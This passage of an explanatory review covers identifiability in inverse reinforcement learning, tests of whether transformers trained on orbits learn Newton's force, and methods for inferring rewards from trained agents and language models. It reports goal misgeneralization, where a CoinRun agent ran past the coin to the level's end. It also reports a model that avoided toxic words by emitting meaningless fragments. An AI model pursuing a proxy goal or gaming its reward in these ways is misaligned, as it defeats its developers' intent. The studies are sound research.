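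Besides optimal and entropy-regularised agents, they consider Boltzmann-rational ones, which choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Here Q is the value of the action if the agent acts optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. Unlike an entropy-regularised agent, a Boltzmann-rational one doesn't take its own future randomness into account.

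| Model the observer assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the real agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Entropy-regularised | A wrong λ, and others with no simple description | A wrong λ |

A wrong λ or β is harmless because it only changes the unit of reward.

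The Boltzmann-rational model is robust, in the weaker sense, to a wide range of errors, but systematic mistakes can still lead an observer who uses it to infer the wrong reward. If a mouse usually turns left out of habit when the food is on the right, its most common action is not its best one, and the observer will conclude that the mouse prefers what is on the left.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate found in 2023 that even when these are nearly right, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be nearly right.

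### How far a small error can move the reward

To show this, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, needed a measure of how different two rewards are. Comparing their numerical values would not work. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values greatly but not what the agent should do, while a tiny reward and its negative have similar values but make opposite behaviour optimal.

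Computing this distance between two rewards takes three steps. The first replaces each reward with the one whose numbers have the smallest sum of squares, among all rewards that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. The second rescales each result so that its sum of squares is 1. The third takes half the straight-line distance between the two resulting lists of numbers.

The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If the angle between the lists is θ, the distance is sin(θ/2), so an angle of 60 degrees gives 0.5 and a right angle gives 0.71. Skalse and Abate give about 0.5 for a right angle, which doesn't match their formula. The distance also limits how much an agent can lose by pursuing the wrong reward. The loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance.

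Their first result concerns small errors in the policy, which are inevitable with limited observations. They prove that if a behavioural model is continuous, as the Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised ones are, no error in the policy is small enough to guarantee a distance below 1. For example, if a mouse chooses cheese over nuts 50.1 per cent of the time and the observer estimates 49.9 per cent, the inferred preference is the opposite of the true one. Ruling out an even split would take about a million choices.

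This example isn't very worrying, because a mouse that is nearly indifferent loses little if it gets the wrong food. Skalse and Abate show that requiring rewards to have some fixed size doesn't exclude such cases, because a large amount of shaping can make up the size while the part that affects behaviour stays tiny. Measuring the size after removing the shaping, and requiring it to be neither too small nor too large, would restore the guarantee for an entropy-regularised agent. But then the observer has to know in advance roughly how strong the agent's preferences are.

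The second, more troubling result is that an observer whose discount factor differs at all from the agent's can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 in any environment where actions make a difference. This applies to all three behavioural models in the table.

Skalse and Abate explain the result with a three-state environment, where the states could be the nest, the corridor and the pantry. The mouse can go straight from the nest to the pantry or pass through the corridor. If it gets a reward of 1 for going straight there, 0 for each step of the detour and nothing afterwards, then with λ = 1 it takes the direct route 73 per cent of the time.

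The mouse's discount factor is 0.89, but the observer believes it is 0.9. The true reward fits what the observer sees. So does a reward of 180 for entering the corridor and −200 for leaving it, because at a discount factor of 0.9 this detour is worth 180 − 0.9 × 200 = 0. At the mouse's actual discount factor of 0.89, the detour would be worth 180 − 178 = 2, more than the 1 for going straight. The inferred reward ranks the two routes in the wrong order, so its distance from the true one is 1.

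The rewards of 180 and −200 are suspiciously extreme, which is typical of such examples. The closer the two discount factors are, the more extreme the rewards must be before the error reverses a preference. If the observer assumed that all rewards were between −10 and 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor could change the value of the detour by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their theorems describe the worst case and that restricting the rewards might avoid some of the problems, provided the true reward is still allowed. The theorems don't establish how large the error will usually be. In the previous section, the observer who mistook a discount factor of 0.4 for 0.5 made serious but not disastrous errors of about a quarter in the rewards for crossing.

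Errors about the environment have the same effect when the reward can depend on the outcome of an action. Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a grid that may or may not be slippery. On a slippery grid, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One possible reward gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If the rewards for other directions are defined similarly, the two are indistinguishable on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where the agent always moves straight, the first favours going right and the second favours going left. An observer who sees an agent go right on a dry grid, but thinks the grid is slippery, could therefore infer a reward that favours going left. As with the discount factor, the theorem covers arbitrarily small errors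 in the transition probabilities.

Observers can also be wrong about which options the agent had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that this mistake can be catastrophic. If someone takes the stairs because the lift is broken, an observer who thinks the lift is working will infer that the person likes climbing stairs.

### Why Newton's inference was more stable

Under Newton's rule for nearly circular orbits, an error of 0.1 degrees in an apsidal angle near 180 degrees changes the inferred exponent of the force law by only about 0.001. Using a slightly wrong law of motion also had little effect on the exponent, since Hall's value for Mercury was still almost exactly −2.

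This stability comes partly from the class of forces that Newton and Hall allowed. They had to find only one number, and changing it always changed the apsidal angle by a corresponding amount. An unrestricted reward has many numbers, and shaping can change them enormously without changing the agent's behaviour. These changes cancel if the observer has the right discount factor, but even a small error in it, multiplied by a large enough change, can outweigh everything else in the reward. Limiting the reward to a few unknown weights can remove this freedom, but the observer must then have chosen the right features.

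### Demonstrators with different shortcomings

An observer could specify only how large an agent's mistakes can be, rather than exactly how the agent makes them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with several imperfect demonstrators who share a reward. For each demonstrator, the observer specifies a limit ε on how far their total reward falls short of the best possible. The demonstrator's behaviour is then compatible with the set of rewards under which this shortfall is at most ε. The true reward must be in every demonstrator's set, so the observer keeps only the rewards common to all the sets.

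Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this common set, and shrinks it if the new demonstrator spends enough time on actions nobody has tried before and has a small enough ε. Kim and colleagues also prove two bounds on the remaining error, which they measure by how far the truly optimal policy can fall short under any reward still in the set. One bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. The other requires each badly wrong reward to be ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit, but doesn't require anyone to be close to optimal.

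They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about some of the portals and otherwise took the best ordinary route. They compared the method with a maximum-entropy method, which assumes that demonstrators are noisily rational and fits one reward to all their behaviour. The table gives the average shortfall, over 20 random maps, of the policy that is optimal under the inferred reward.

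| | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Each new demonstrator knows one more portal: declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each new demonstrator knows one more portal: maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each demonstrator knows a different portal: declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each demonstrator knows a different portal: maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew only one portal, nearly all of them walked past any given portal. The maximum-entropy method tends to give higher rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, so it learned almost nothing from the extra demonstrators. The other method could combine what each demonstrator knew, even though none was close to optimal.

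Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with a small language model. They trained it to score solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as addition and division. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. When trained on all five, the model scored a fully correct solution higher than one with at most one wrong call 75 per cent of the time, up from 64 per cent with one demonstrator. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, worse than guessing.

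The declared limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. They exclude a demonstrator who always does the worst possible thing, and observing behaviour can't confirm them. If a limit is too strict, the set may exclude the true reward, and the proofs assume this never happens. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking performance. A constant reward also remains in the set, as it does with perfect agents. To avoid choosing it, they select the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a policy they assume is much worse.

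### Inferring beliefs as well as preferences

The demonstrators on the grid all wanted to reach the goal, but they took different routes because they had different beliefs about the portals. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the agent knows how its environment works. If the observer must also infer the agent's beliefs, the number of unknowns grows quickly.

In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust treat the discount factor, the reward and the agent's beliefs about what each action will lead to as three parts of one hidden structure, and explain that behaviour can't identify all three without further restrictions. For the mouse in two rooms, there are nine unknowns: the discount factor, four rewards, and the mouse's four estimates of how likely each action is to take it to the other room. But its policy provides only two independent numbers.

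A mouse that stays in the nest may wrongly believe the door is jammed, or it may not want the food. If it found out that the door worked, it would start crossing in the first case but stay where it was in the second.

Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. Another option is to fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of where professional tennis players aim their serves. If we assume, reasonably, that the server wants to win the game, we can infer from the direction chosen at each score how the server thinks direction affects the chance of winning. Researchers can then compare these beliefs with how often each kind of serve succeeds.

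This works because the rules of tennis define winning. No such rules define what a person wants from a job or a medical treatment, so a surprising choice could reflect an unusual preference or a mistaken belief. To tell which, the observer needs evidence about the preference or the belief from something other than the choice, for example by asking the person what they expect to happen.

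## Neural networks trained on orbits: do they find the force?

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network that predicts where planets will go, as Kepler could, also learns the force that Newton inferred from their motion. Because the planets are simulated, the force law is known and can be compared with what the network learned. By contrast, nobody can check an inferred preference against a person's real one.

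### Predicting the next position

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable parameters. Most language models are transformers, and they learn to predict the next token, usually a piece of a word, from the text before it. To turn orbits into sequences of tokens, Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, which gave 20 billion tokens. They recorded positions every week in half the sequences and every six months in the other half.

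The simulation left out the gravity between planets, so each planet followed a perfect ellipse with its star at a focus. Newton could infer an inverse-square force from one such ellipse, so the data were more than enough to identify how the force varies with distance.

The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. Compared with assuming the planet would stay where it was, the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

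A network doesn't need to learn the force to predict this accurately. Because these orbits close, it could in principle forecast a planet's position by looking up where the planet was one orbit earlier. So although a mathematician can infer a great deal about the force from the fact that the orbits close, closure also makes it easier to predict the motion without learning the force.

### The inductive bias probe

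A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate from a few examples in some ways rather than others. Vafa and colleagues argue that a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate from a solar system's state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. Suppose a weekly record and a six-monthly record both end with identical planets in the same place, moving at the same velocity around identical stars. If the network learns to predict a new quantity that depends only on the state, it should give the same answer for both records, even though they contain different numbers.

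The inductive bias probe tests this in five steps:

1. Choose a random linear function of the state, and calculate its value at one moment in each of 100 sequences.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples. This means continuing its training so that it outputs the new quantity instead of the next position.
3. Repeat with other functions to get 100 fine-tuned copies, and run them all on the same new sequences.
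4. For each pair of new sequences x and x′, calculate I(x, x′) = −average of [m(x) − m(x′)]², where m(x) is a copy's answer for x and the average is over all the copies. A value near zero means that the copies treat the two sequences alike.
5. Do the same for an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state as its input, and compare the results.

If the network extrapolated from the state, it would give similar answers for two sequences whenever the oracle did. But its answers were often similar for very different states and different for very similar ones.

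Part of this test may have been impossible to pass. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path when its star is far heavier, so the network could not have worked out the mass from the positions, while the oracle received it as an input. Vafa and colleagues also ran a fairer version with pairs of bodies of comparable mass. Both bodies then move noticeably around their common centre, so their paths reveal both masses. The researchers also gave the network two labelled moments from each sequence and tested it on the rest of it, but the network still did poorly.

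Work on the board game Othello hints at what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the moves of 20 million games, and its top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. When they fine-tuned it on new tasks, it tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same moves. It seems to have kept the distinctions it needed to predict the next move and lost some of the others.

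### Five wrong laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then tested directly whether the network had found the force. They fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet in our solar system, using the true force at 1 per cent of the points as examples. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

Next they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is the planet's mass. Three of the five did not include the distance. For the pairs of bodies with comparable masses, the search returned m₁/eʳ.

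An oracle given the true state as its input did much better. It predicted the force at each new state from the forces at the two most similar states among its examples. Symbolic regression on these predictions gave Newton's law in all five samples. Symbolic regression can therefore find the law when the predictions follow it, but the oracle had an easier task because it did not have to extract the state from a list of positions.

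Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it applies a different law to each sample. That may read too much into the formulas, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same set of test systems. The search may have found no short formula that fitted well and returned a different poor one each time. Either way, the network was not applying Newton's law.

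They also ran a small version of the test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and 10 of 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. All three models are now well behind the best available.

### Did fine-tuning erase the force?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and blamed the fine-tuning test, which changes the network's parameters and so might destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They instead froze the network and used a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, with weights chosen so that the sum matches some quantity as closely as possible.

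On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the linear probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. A linear probe applied to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had partly converted positions into forces. After full fine-tuning, the network's own estimates had a correlation of only 0.05. For Jupiter the correlation was about −0.9, as if the Sun repelled the planet. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had mostly altered the network's deeper layers, where information about speed and distance became harder to read.

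They suggest this happened because every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, which made a shortcut possible. That is a fair criticism of the solar-system test, but Vafa and colleagues varied the stars' masses in the larger test that produced the five formulas.

The frozen network did not contain a clean version of Newton's law either. Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the probe's estimates, and the best formula was 0.1/r² plus a term made of sines. Unlike in Newton's law, the masses did not multiply the inverse-square part. The simplest formula, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes the force grow with distance. For Venus, the correlation fell to about 0.4.

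The two studies partly answer different questions. A linear probe shows whether researchers can extract the force from the network, while fine-tuning shows whether the network uses it when learning something new. Vafa and colleagues had already argued that many quantities may be readable from the same activations, and that a probe can't show which the network uses.

### Three changes that bring out the force

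Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the original network had failed and made three changes.

They first replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. In the original design, each bin starts with its own random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones. The network has to learn which bins are close together, and it had learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained lists with an R² of 0.86. In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned map, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. By that formula, ten times as many bins require about 14 times as much data to keep the error the same.

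When a network forecasts many steps ahead in continuous coordinates, it uses its own predictions as inputs, and small errors build up until the planet falls into the star or flies off. The second change added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every data size tested.

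The third change was to shorten the window, the number of past positions that the network can use. If x(t) is the planet's position at time t, A its acceleration and Δt a short time step, then

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + A(Δt)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term is the planet's small fall towards the star, which Newton also used in his geometrical argument. With a window of two positions, the network can calculate the straight line but has to work out the fall from the planet's distance and direction, which amounts to calculating the force. With a window of 100, it can instead fit an ellipse to the path and continue the curve.

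| | Window of 2 positions | Window of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for reading the force | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| R² for reading the ellipse's size, shape and direction | About 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Long-range forecasts | Less accurate | More accurate |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The networks differ only in degree, since each also contains a fair approximation of what the other represents best. The Keplerian network forecasts better because an error in one position matters less when the network can use 99 others. Choosing between them by their forecasts would therefore mean picking the one that represents the force less well.

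The result depends on every star in these simulations having the same mass, so that the planet's position alone determined its acceleration. If the masses varied, two positions would not be enough to predict the third, because the same two positions could belong to a planet accelerating quickly towards a heavy star or slowly towards a light one. A network would need at least three positions to work out the acceleration and, from that, the star's mass. The experiment does not show whether a network with a short window would learn how the force depends on mass.

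### What a linear probe can miss

A high R² from a linear probe is weaker evidence than it looks. If we rearrange the equation above, the acceleration is approximately

[x(t + Δt) − 2x(t) + x(t − Δt)]/(Δt)²,

which is a weighted sum of three positions. Suppose one of the network's layers holds the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next. A linear probe can then read the acceleration from that layer, even if the network made its prediction without calculating any force. To find out whether the network uses the force, researchers would have to change the activations that represent it and see whether the predicted path bends accordingly.

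Linear probes can also miss a quantity that the network represents nonlinearly. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers also have to know what to look for. They could test for Newton's force and Kepler's ellipse because both were already known, but they could not have used a probe to find a law that nobody had thought of.

In another success of this kind, *JEPA-Anything* (2026) trained a network on simulated positions and velocities without physical labels, then looked for regular frequencies in the network's internal activity. These frequencies scaled with orbit size to the power −1.4991, almost exactly the −1.5 of Kepler's third law. This relation is a consequence of the force, and we still need Newton's second law to derive the force from it.

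### Better forecasts without a better force

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (November 2026), Christou, Kar and colleagues tested whether forecasting and force learning improve together. They trained transformers about the same size as the original on 100,000 single-planet systems and gave some of them extra help. One version also had to predict the planet's angular momentum during training, which on average cut the mean squared error of its forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14 square astronomical units, although the plain version's results varied widely between training runs.

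The best forecaster had an added component that calculated how the bodies moved relative to one another, and its error was 0.06. But angular momentum, which should stay constant, drifted more in its predictions than in those of a similar network without the component.

Christou and colleagues then fine-tuned each network on 25 force values per orbit and scored the direction of its predicted forces, where 1 is perfect and 0 means a right angle to the true force on average. The plain transformer scored 0.34. The highest score was 0.54, from a network that used positions relative to the star and had learned to predict how its internal representation of each planet would change. A different network was the best forecaster. Even 0.54 is poor, because the force always points straight at the star. These force results come from a single training run of each network, so the ranking could change.

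### Learners that recover the law

A few years earlier, a different kind of network had recovered Newton's law from real data. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of positions and velocities for the Sun, the planets and their larger moons, 31 bodies in all. A graph network represents each body as a point and each possible interaction as a line between two points.

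Lemos and colleagues used the same small neural network to calculate the force between every pair of bodies from their separation. They made the forces on the two bodies equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. They then added up the forces on each body and divided by an adjustable mass to get its acceleration, using the second law. They also rotated the whole system at random during training so that the network would not favor any direction. Training adjusted the force function and the masses until the accelerations matched the observed ones.

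Symbolic regression on the force function then gave Newton's formula. The estimated masses were off by 9.1 per cent on average, but when Lemos and colleagues replaced the neural network with the formula and estimated the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The formula also forecast the orbits better than the network they had extracted it from. Some masses remained uncertain, as they would for any learner. Mercury and Venus have no moons and hardly affect the other bodies, so the data contain little information about their masses. Lemos and colleagues call such masses "unidentifiable".

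The graph network succeeded partly because its designers allowed it to represent only pairwise forces consistent with Newton's second and third laws, whereas the transformer could represent almost any rule for continuing a sequence. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), a review, concludes that "predictive equivalence is not mechanistic equivalence". It also warns that building in physics too rigidly can hide the effect researchers hope to find. A network that allowed only forces dependent on distance could have fitted Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds, as Hall did, but could not have found curved space-time.

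Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) used fewer built-in assumptions in *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance*. From 30 years of daily positions for 308 asteroids, their method recovered the equal-area law, the inverse-square force and the formula for the energy. It first fits a smooth function to each path to calculate precise velocities and accelerations, then searches for short equations that connect them, without being restricted to a fixed list of terms. The method also found that the equations stay the same under rotation, and used this to work out the coefficient of the r(dθ/dt)² term instead of estimating it from the data.

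### When the data are the obstacle

The asteroids and the 31 bodies show that orbital data can be enough to recover the law. The original transformer also had enough data, at least to determine how the force varies with distance, but it did not apply the law when tested. It therefore failed because of how it learned, not because the law was unidentifiable. In other cases, the data do not determine the law, so no learner could recover it.

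Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, give a way to tell these cases apart. For two candidate laws f and g, they calculate

D = average of |f(x) − g(x)|² over the states x that the system visits.

If D is zero, the laws produce identical data, so no amount of data can separate them. For example, gravity and a linear spring explain a circular orbit equally well. If D is small but positive, the number of observations needed to separate the laws grows in proportion to 1/D.

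Suppose both laws give a pull of 1 at a distance of 1, and the planet's orbit has a small eccentricity e. When the distance rises by 1 per cent, gravity weakens by 2 per cent and the spring's pull grows by 1 per cent, so the laws differ by 3 per cent. Averaged over the orbit, D is about 9e²/2. The observer therefore needs four times as many observations if the eccentricity is halved, and can't tell the laws apart if it is zero.

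Gallo and colleagues tested two equation-finding programs on a simple model of the atmosphere. When the model had settled into a steady state, both programs did badly, even when limited to the terms in the true equations. When the model moved in a small repeating cycle, one program found equations that predicted new data perfectly on two of five runs, even though it was given none of the true terms. A completely wrong law can therefore produce perfect forecasts, as long as the system never visits a state where that law's predictions differ from the true law's.

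Language models have all been trained on text containing Newton's law, so they might recall it instead of inferring it. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) avoids this by testing AI agents on an invented universe of two bodies, with an inverse-square attraction, a short-range correction and a hidden property of each body that affects its motion. This law exists only in the paper's code, and a setting controls whether the data identify it. If an agent fails when the law is identifiable, the fault lies with the agent.

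### What planets cannot show about rewards

These experiments show that a network can predict very well without representing the cause of what it predicts in a form it can use elsewhere. That should make us cautious about inferring that a network represents people's preferences because it predicts their choices accurately. But the experiments don't show that it would fail to represent them. The networks that failed on orbits had particular designs and training data, and modest changes led to networks that did represent the force.

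The experimenters could also calculate the true force at any point, use some of the values as labels, and test the predictions against the rest. A linear probe for a person's reward would need true rewards as labels.

Even a successful probe might not reveal which reward an agent has. Suppose we train a network to predict the choices of the entropy-regularised mouse with λ = 1. To predict well, the network has to produce the probability of each action, and the logarithms of those probabilities are one of the many rewards that fit the mouse's behaviour. We could therefore extract a reward from any network that predicted the mouse well, without learning which reward the mouse has. The orbit experiments don't have this ambiguity, because a planet's acceleration doesn't depend on its future.

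## Reward inference tested on trained agents, people and animals

Experimenters can choose a trained agent's reward, just as they choose the force on a simulated planet, and then check whether a method recovers it from the agent's behaviour. For people and animals, the best available test is whether an inferred reward predicts their behaviour, preferably after their environment has changed.

### Changing the environment after learning the reward

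Fu, Luo and Levine ran an early test of this kind in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their method trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a learner's, and trains the learner to behave in ways the classifier labels as the expert's. The classifier's score includes a reward g and a separate shaping term, γh(s′) − h(s), so that the shaping can be captured by h and kept out of g.

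In one experiment, the expert steered a point around a wall to a target, and the experimenters then moved the gap in the wall to the other side. In another, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. When g could depend only on the state, a new policy trained on g did almost as well with the moved gap as one trained on the true reward. The disabled robot also learned to walk, but it scored less than half as much as with the true reward. When g could also depend on the action, the new policies failed in both experiments.

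Rolland and colleagues tested rewards that do depend on the action. Their agent moved around a grid of 100 squares, and with probability α it landed on a random neighbouring square instead of the one it had chosen. Each square had its own reward, and there were penalties of 30 for moving right, 20 for down and 10 for left. From the agent's policies at α = 0.2 and α = 0.4, they recovered all 400 rewards up to a single constant. Using policies from two discount factors instead worked equally well.

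They also generated 100 random environments with 18 states and five actions each, and their rank condition for identifying the reward held in every one. This probably makes the condition look easier to meet than it is, because random environments rarely include a variable that no action affects, such as the weather. Their simulated firm did face such a variable. After observing the firm at volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, they inferred a wrong reward that still gave the right policy at a volatility of 0.6.

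The method received the exact policies in these experiments, so they didn't test how many demonstrations it would need. An example in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the number can be very large. A mouse gets a reward of 1 for each step in the pantry and 0 for each step in the nest, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. In the first environment, its next step is in the nest with probability 3/4, whatever it does. In the second, that probability is 1/4, but one of the mouse's actions in the nest raises it by a small amount β.

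Any β above zero passes the rank test. But if β is 0.01, the mouse takes that action 49.8 per cent of the time, and a mouse with the opposite reward takes it 50.2 per cent of the time. An observer would need roughly 200,000 choices to tell them apart. The difference in reward would matter in a third environment, where the mouse can decide whether to stay in the pantry, because the first mouse leaves on 34 per cent of its steps and the second on 64 per cent.

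Choosing better environments can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment in which it next observes the expert. The learner first cycles through all available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then uses this estimate to calculate which environment would give the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

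They measure error by how much true reward an agent trained on the inferred reward would lose in the worst available environment. This loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, however many environments are available. In their experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods used. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how noisy the expert is.

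Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pool data from many agents with different rewards in one environment. They assume that a few shared components make up all the rewards, so an agent need not visit every state as long as others do. The rewards they inferred led to smaller losses in new environments than the rewards inferred by competing methods.

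If several rewards still fit, a method has to choose one or combine them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out that some methods choose one arbitrarily and then use it in a new environment. Others average over the possible rewards, which requires deciding in advance how likely each one is. The paper shows that the most popular way of doing so is biased.

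### An agent that ran past the coin

In simulations like Rolland's, the agent pursues the chosen reward because the experimenters calculate its policy from it. An agent that learns by trial and error may end up pursuing something else.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

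The agent's behaviour in training was consistent with two goals: getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. An observer who inferred from the training levels that the goal was the coin would have matched the training reward perfectly and still wrongly predicted what the agent did next. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the failure less common, because the two goals no longer always coincided.

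So even when we know an agent's training reward, we may not know what the agent is pursuing. This matters for the studies of language models, which compare inferred rewards with the ones used in training.

### Language models with a known training reward

Developers often train a language model further with a reward model, which scores the language model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model learns from people's judgements. Researchers who supply the reward model themselves can check whether inverse reinforcement learning recovers it.

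In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) inferred rewards from two small language models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters, that they had trained to avoid toxic language. They looked for a reward that scored non-toxic text above toxic text by a clear margin. The reward inferred from the smaller model correctly classified 84 per cent of 500 test sentences, and the reward inferred from the larger model classified 89 per cent correctly. This was slightly better than the original reward, so accuracy in classifying toxic text is a poor measure of how closely an inferred reward matches the original.

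They also trained new models on the inferred rewards. The table gives the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts.

| | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| After training on the original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| After training on the inferred reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |

The result for the smaller model is informative because the original reward had nearly halved that model's toxicity. The original reward had barely changed the larger model, so any reward with little effect would have passed the test.

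To study ambiguity, Joselowitz and colleagues saved the inferred reward after each of 60 passes through the training data. Eight of these rewards classified text about equally well but gave it quite different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded clean text. Part of this difference is superficial, because adding a constant to every score turns the first kind of reward into the second without changing which answers score higher. The 60 rewards also came from a single run, so they don't show how much separate runs would differ. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest choosing whichever reward suits the task, or combining several. That may help someone training another model, but it provides no evidence about the first model's goal.

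*The Alignment Auditor* estimates a range of rewards that fit, and narrows it over five rounds of data. With a model of about a billion parameters, the estimate ranked the trained model's answer above the original model's 76.0 per cent of the time after one round and 75.2 per cent after five, so the extra rounds brought no improvement on this measure. They did help in training. A model trained on the first-round reward avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward did, and the answers stayed coherent.

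The paper's measure of the remaining ambiguity, the logarithm of a volume, fell from −196 to −897. Because the volume has many dimensions, even a fall this large can reflect a small narrowing in each one. If it has 2,048 dimensions, the size of this model's internal states, the range of plausible weights narrowed by only about 16 per cent in a typical dimension. Exact Bayesian inference would give the same answer whether the data arrived all at once or in five parts, so the narrowing must come from additional data or from the paper's approximation.

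The range of plausible rewards helped the researchers find text on which the inferred reward could not be trusted. They added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to detect the affected answers. When they ranked answers by how much the plausible rewards disagreed, an affected answer ranked above an unaffected one about 87 per cent of the time, whereas ranking by an ordinary toxicity score did little better than chance.

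*IR³* recovers the reward by comparing a model before and after training. If training has found the best trade-off between reward and staying close to the original model, then for two answers y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt,

R(y₁) − R(y₂) = β log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)],

where π₀ and π give each answer's probability before and after, and β sets how strongly training discourages change. For example, if one answer goes from 10 to 30 per cent and another from 20 to 10, the first has a reward higher by β log 6, or about 1.8β. Because the method treats a whole answer as a single action, there are no future rewards to confuse with immediate ones. All that remains hidden is β and a constant for each prompt.

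In practice, answers are too varied to tabulate their probabilities. Instead, the researchers trained a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contained four answers from the original model. They tested this on five known reward models, with three runs for each. The inferred and true rewards ranked answers similarly, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.89, and agreed on which of two answers was better 84 to 88 per cent of the time. Correlations for the same reward model differed by no more than about 0.02 between runs.

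A judge preferred the answers of a model trained on the inferred reward to those of the original trained model 46 to 49 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if the two were equally good. A method that copied the original model's preferences without producing a separate reward came even closer, at 49.6 per cent compared with 48.1 for the inferred reward. A close match in behaviour therefore does not show that a reward has been recovered, and *IR³* does not claim to recover the exact one.

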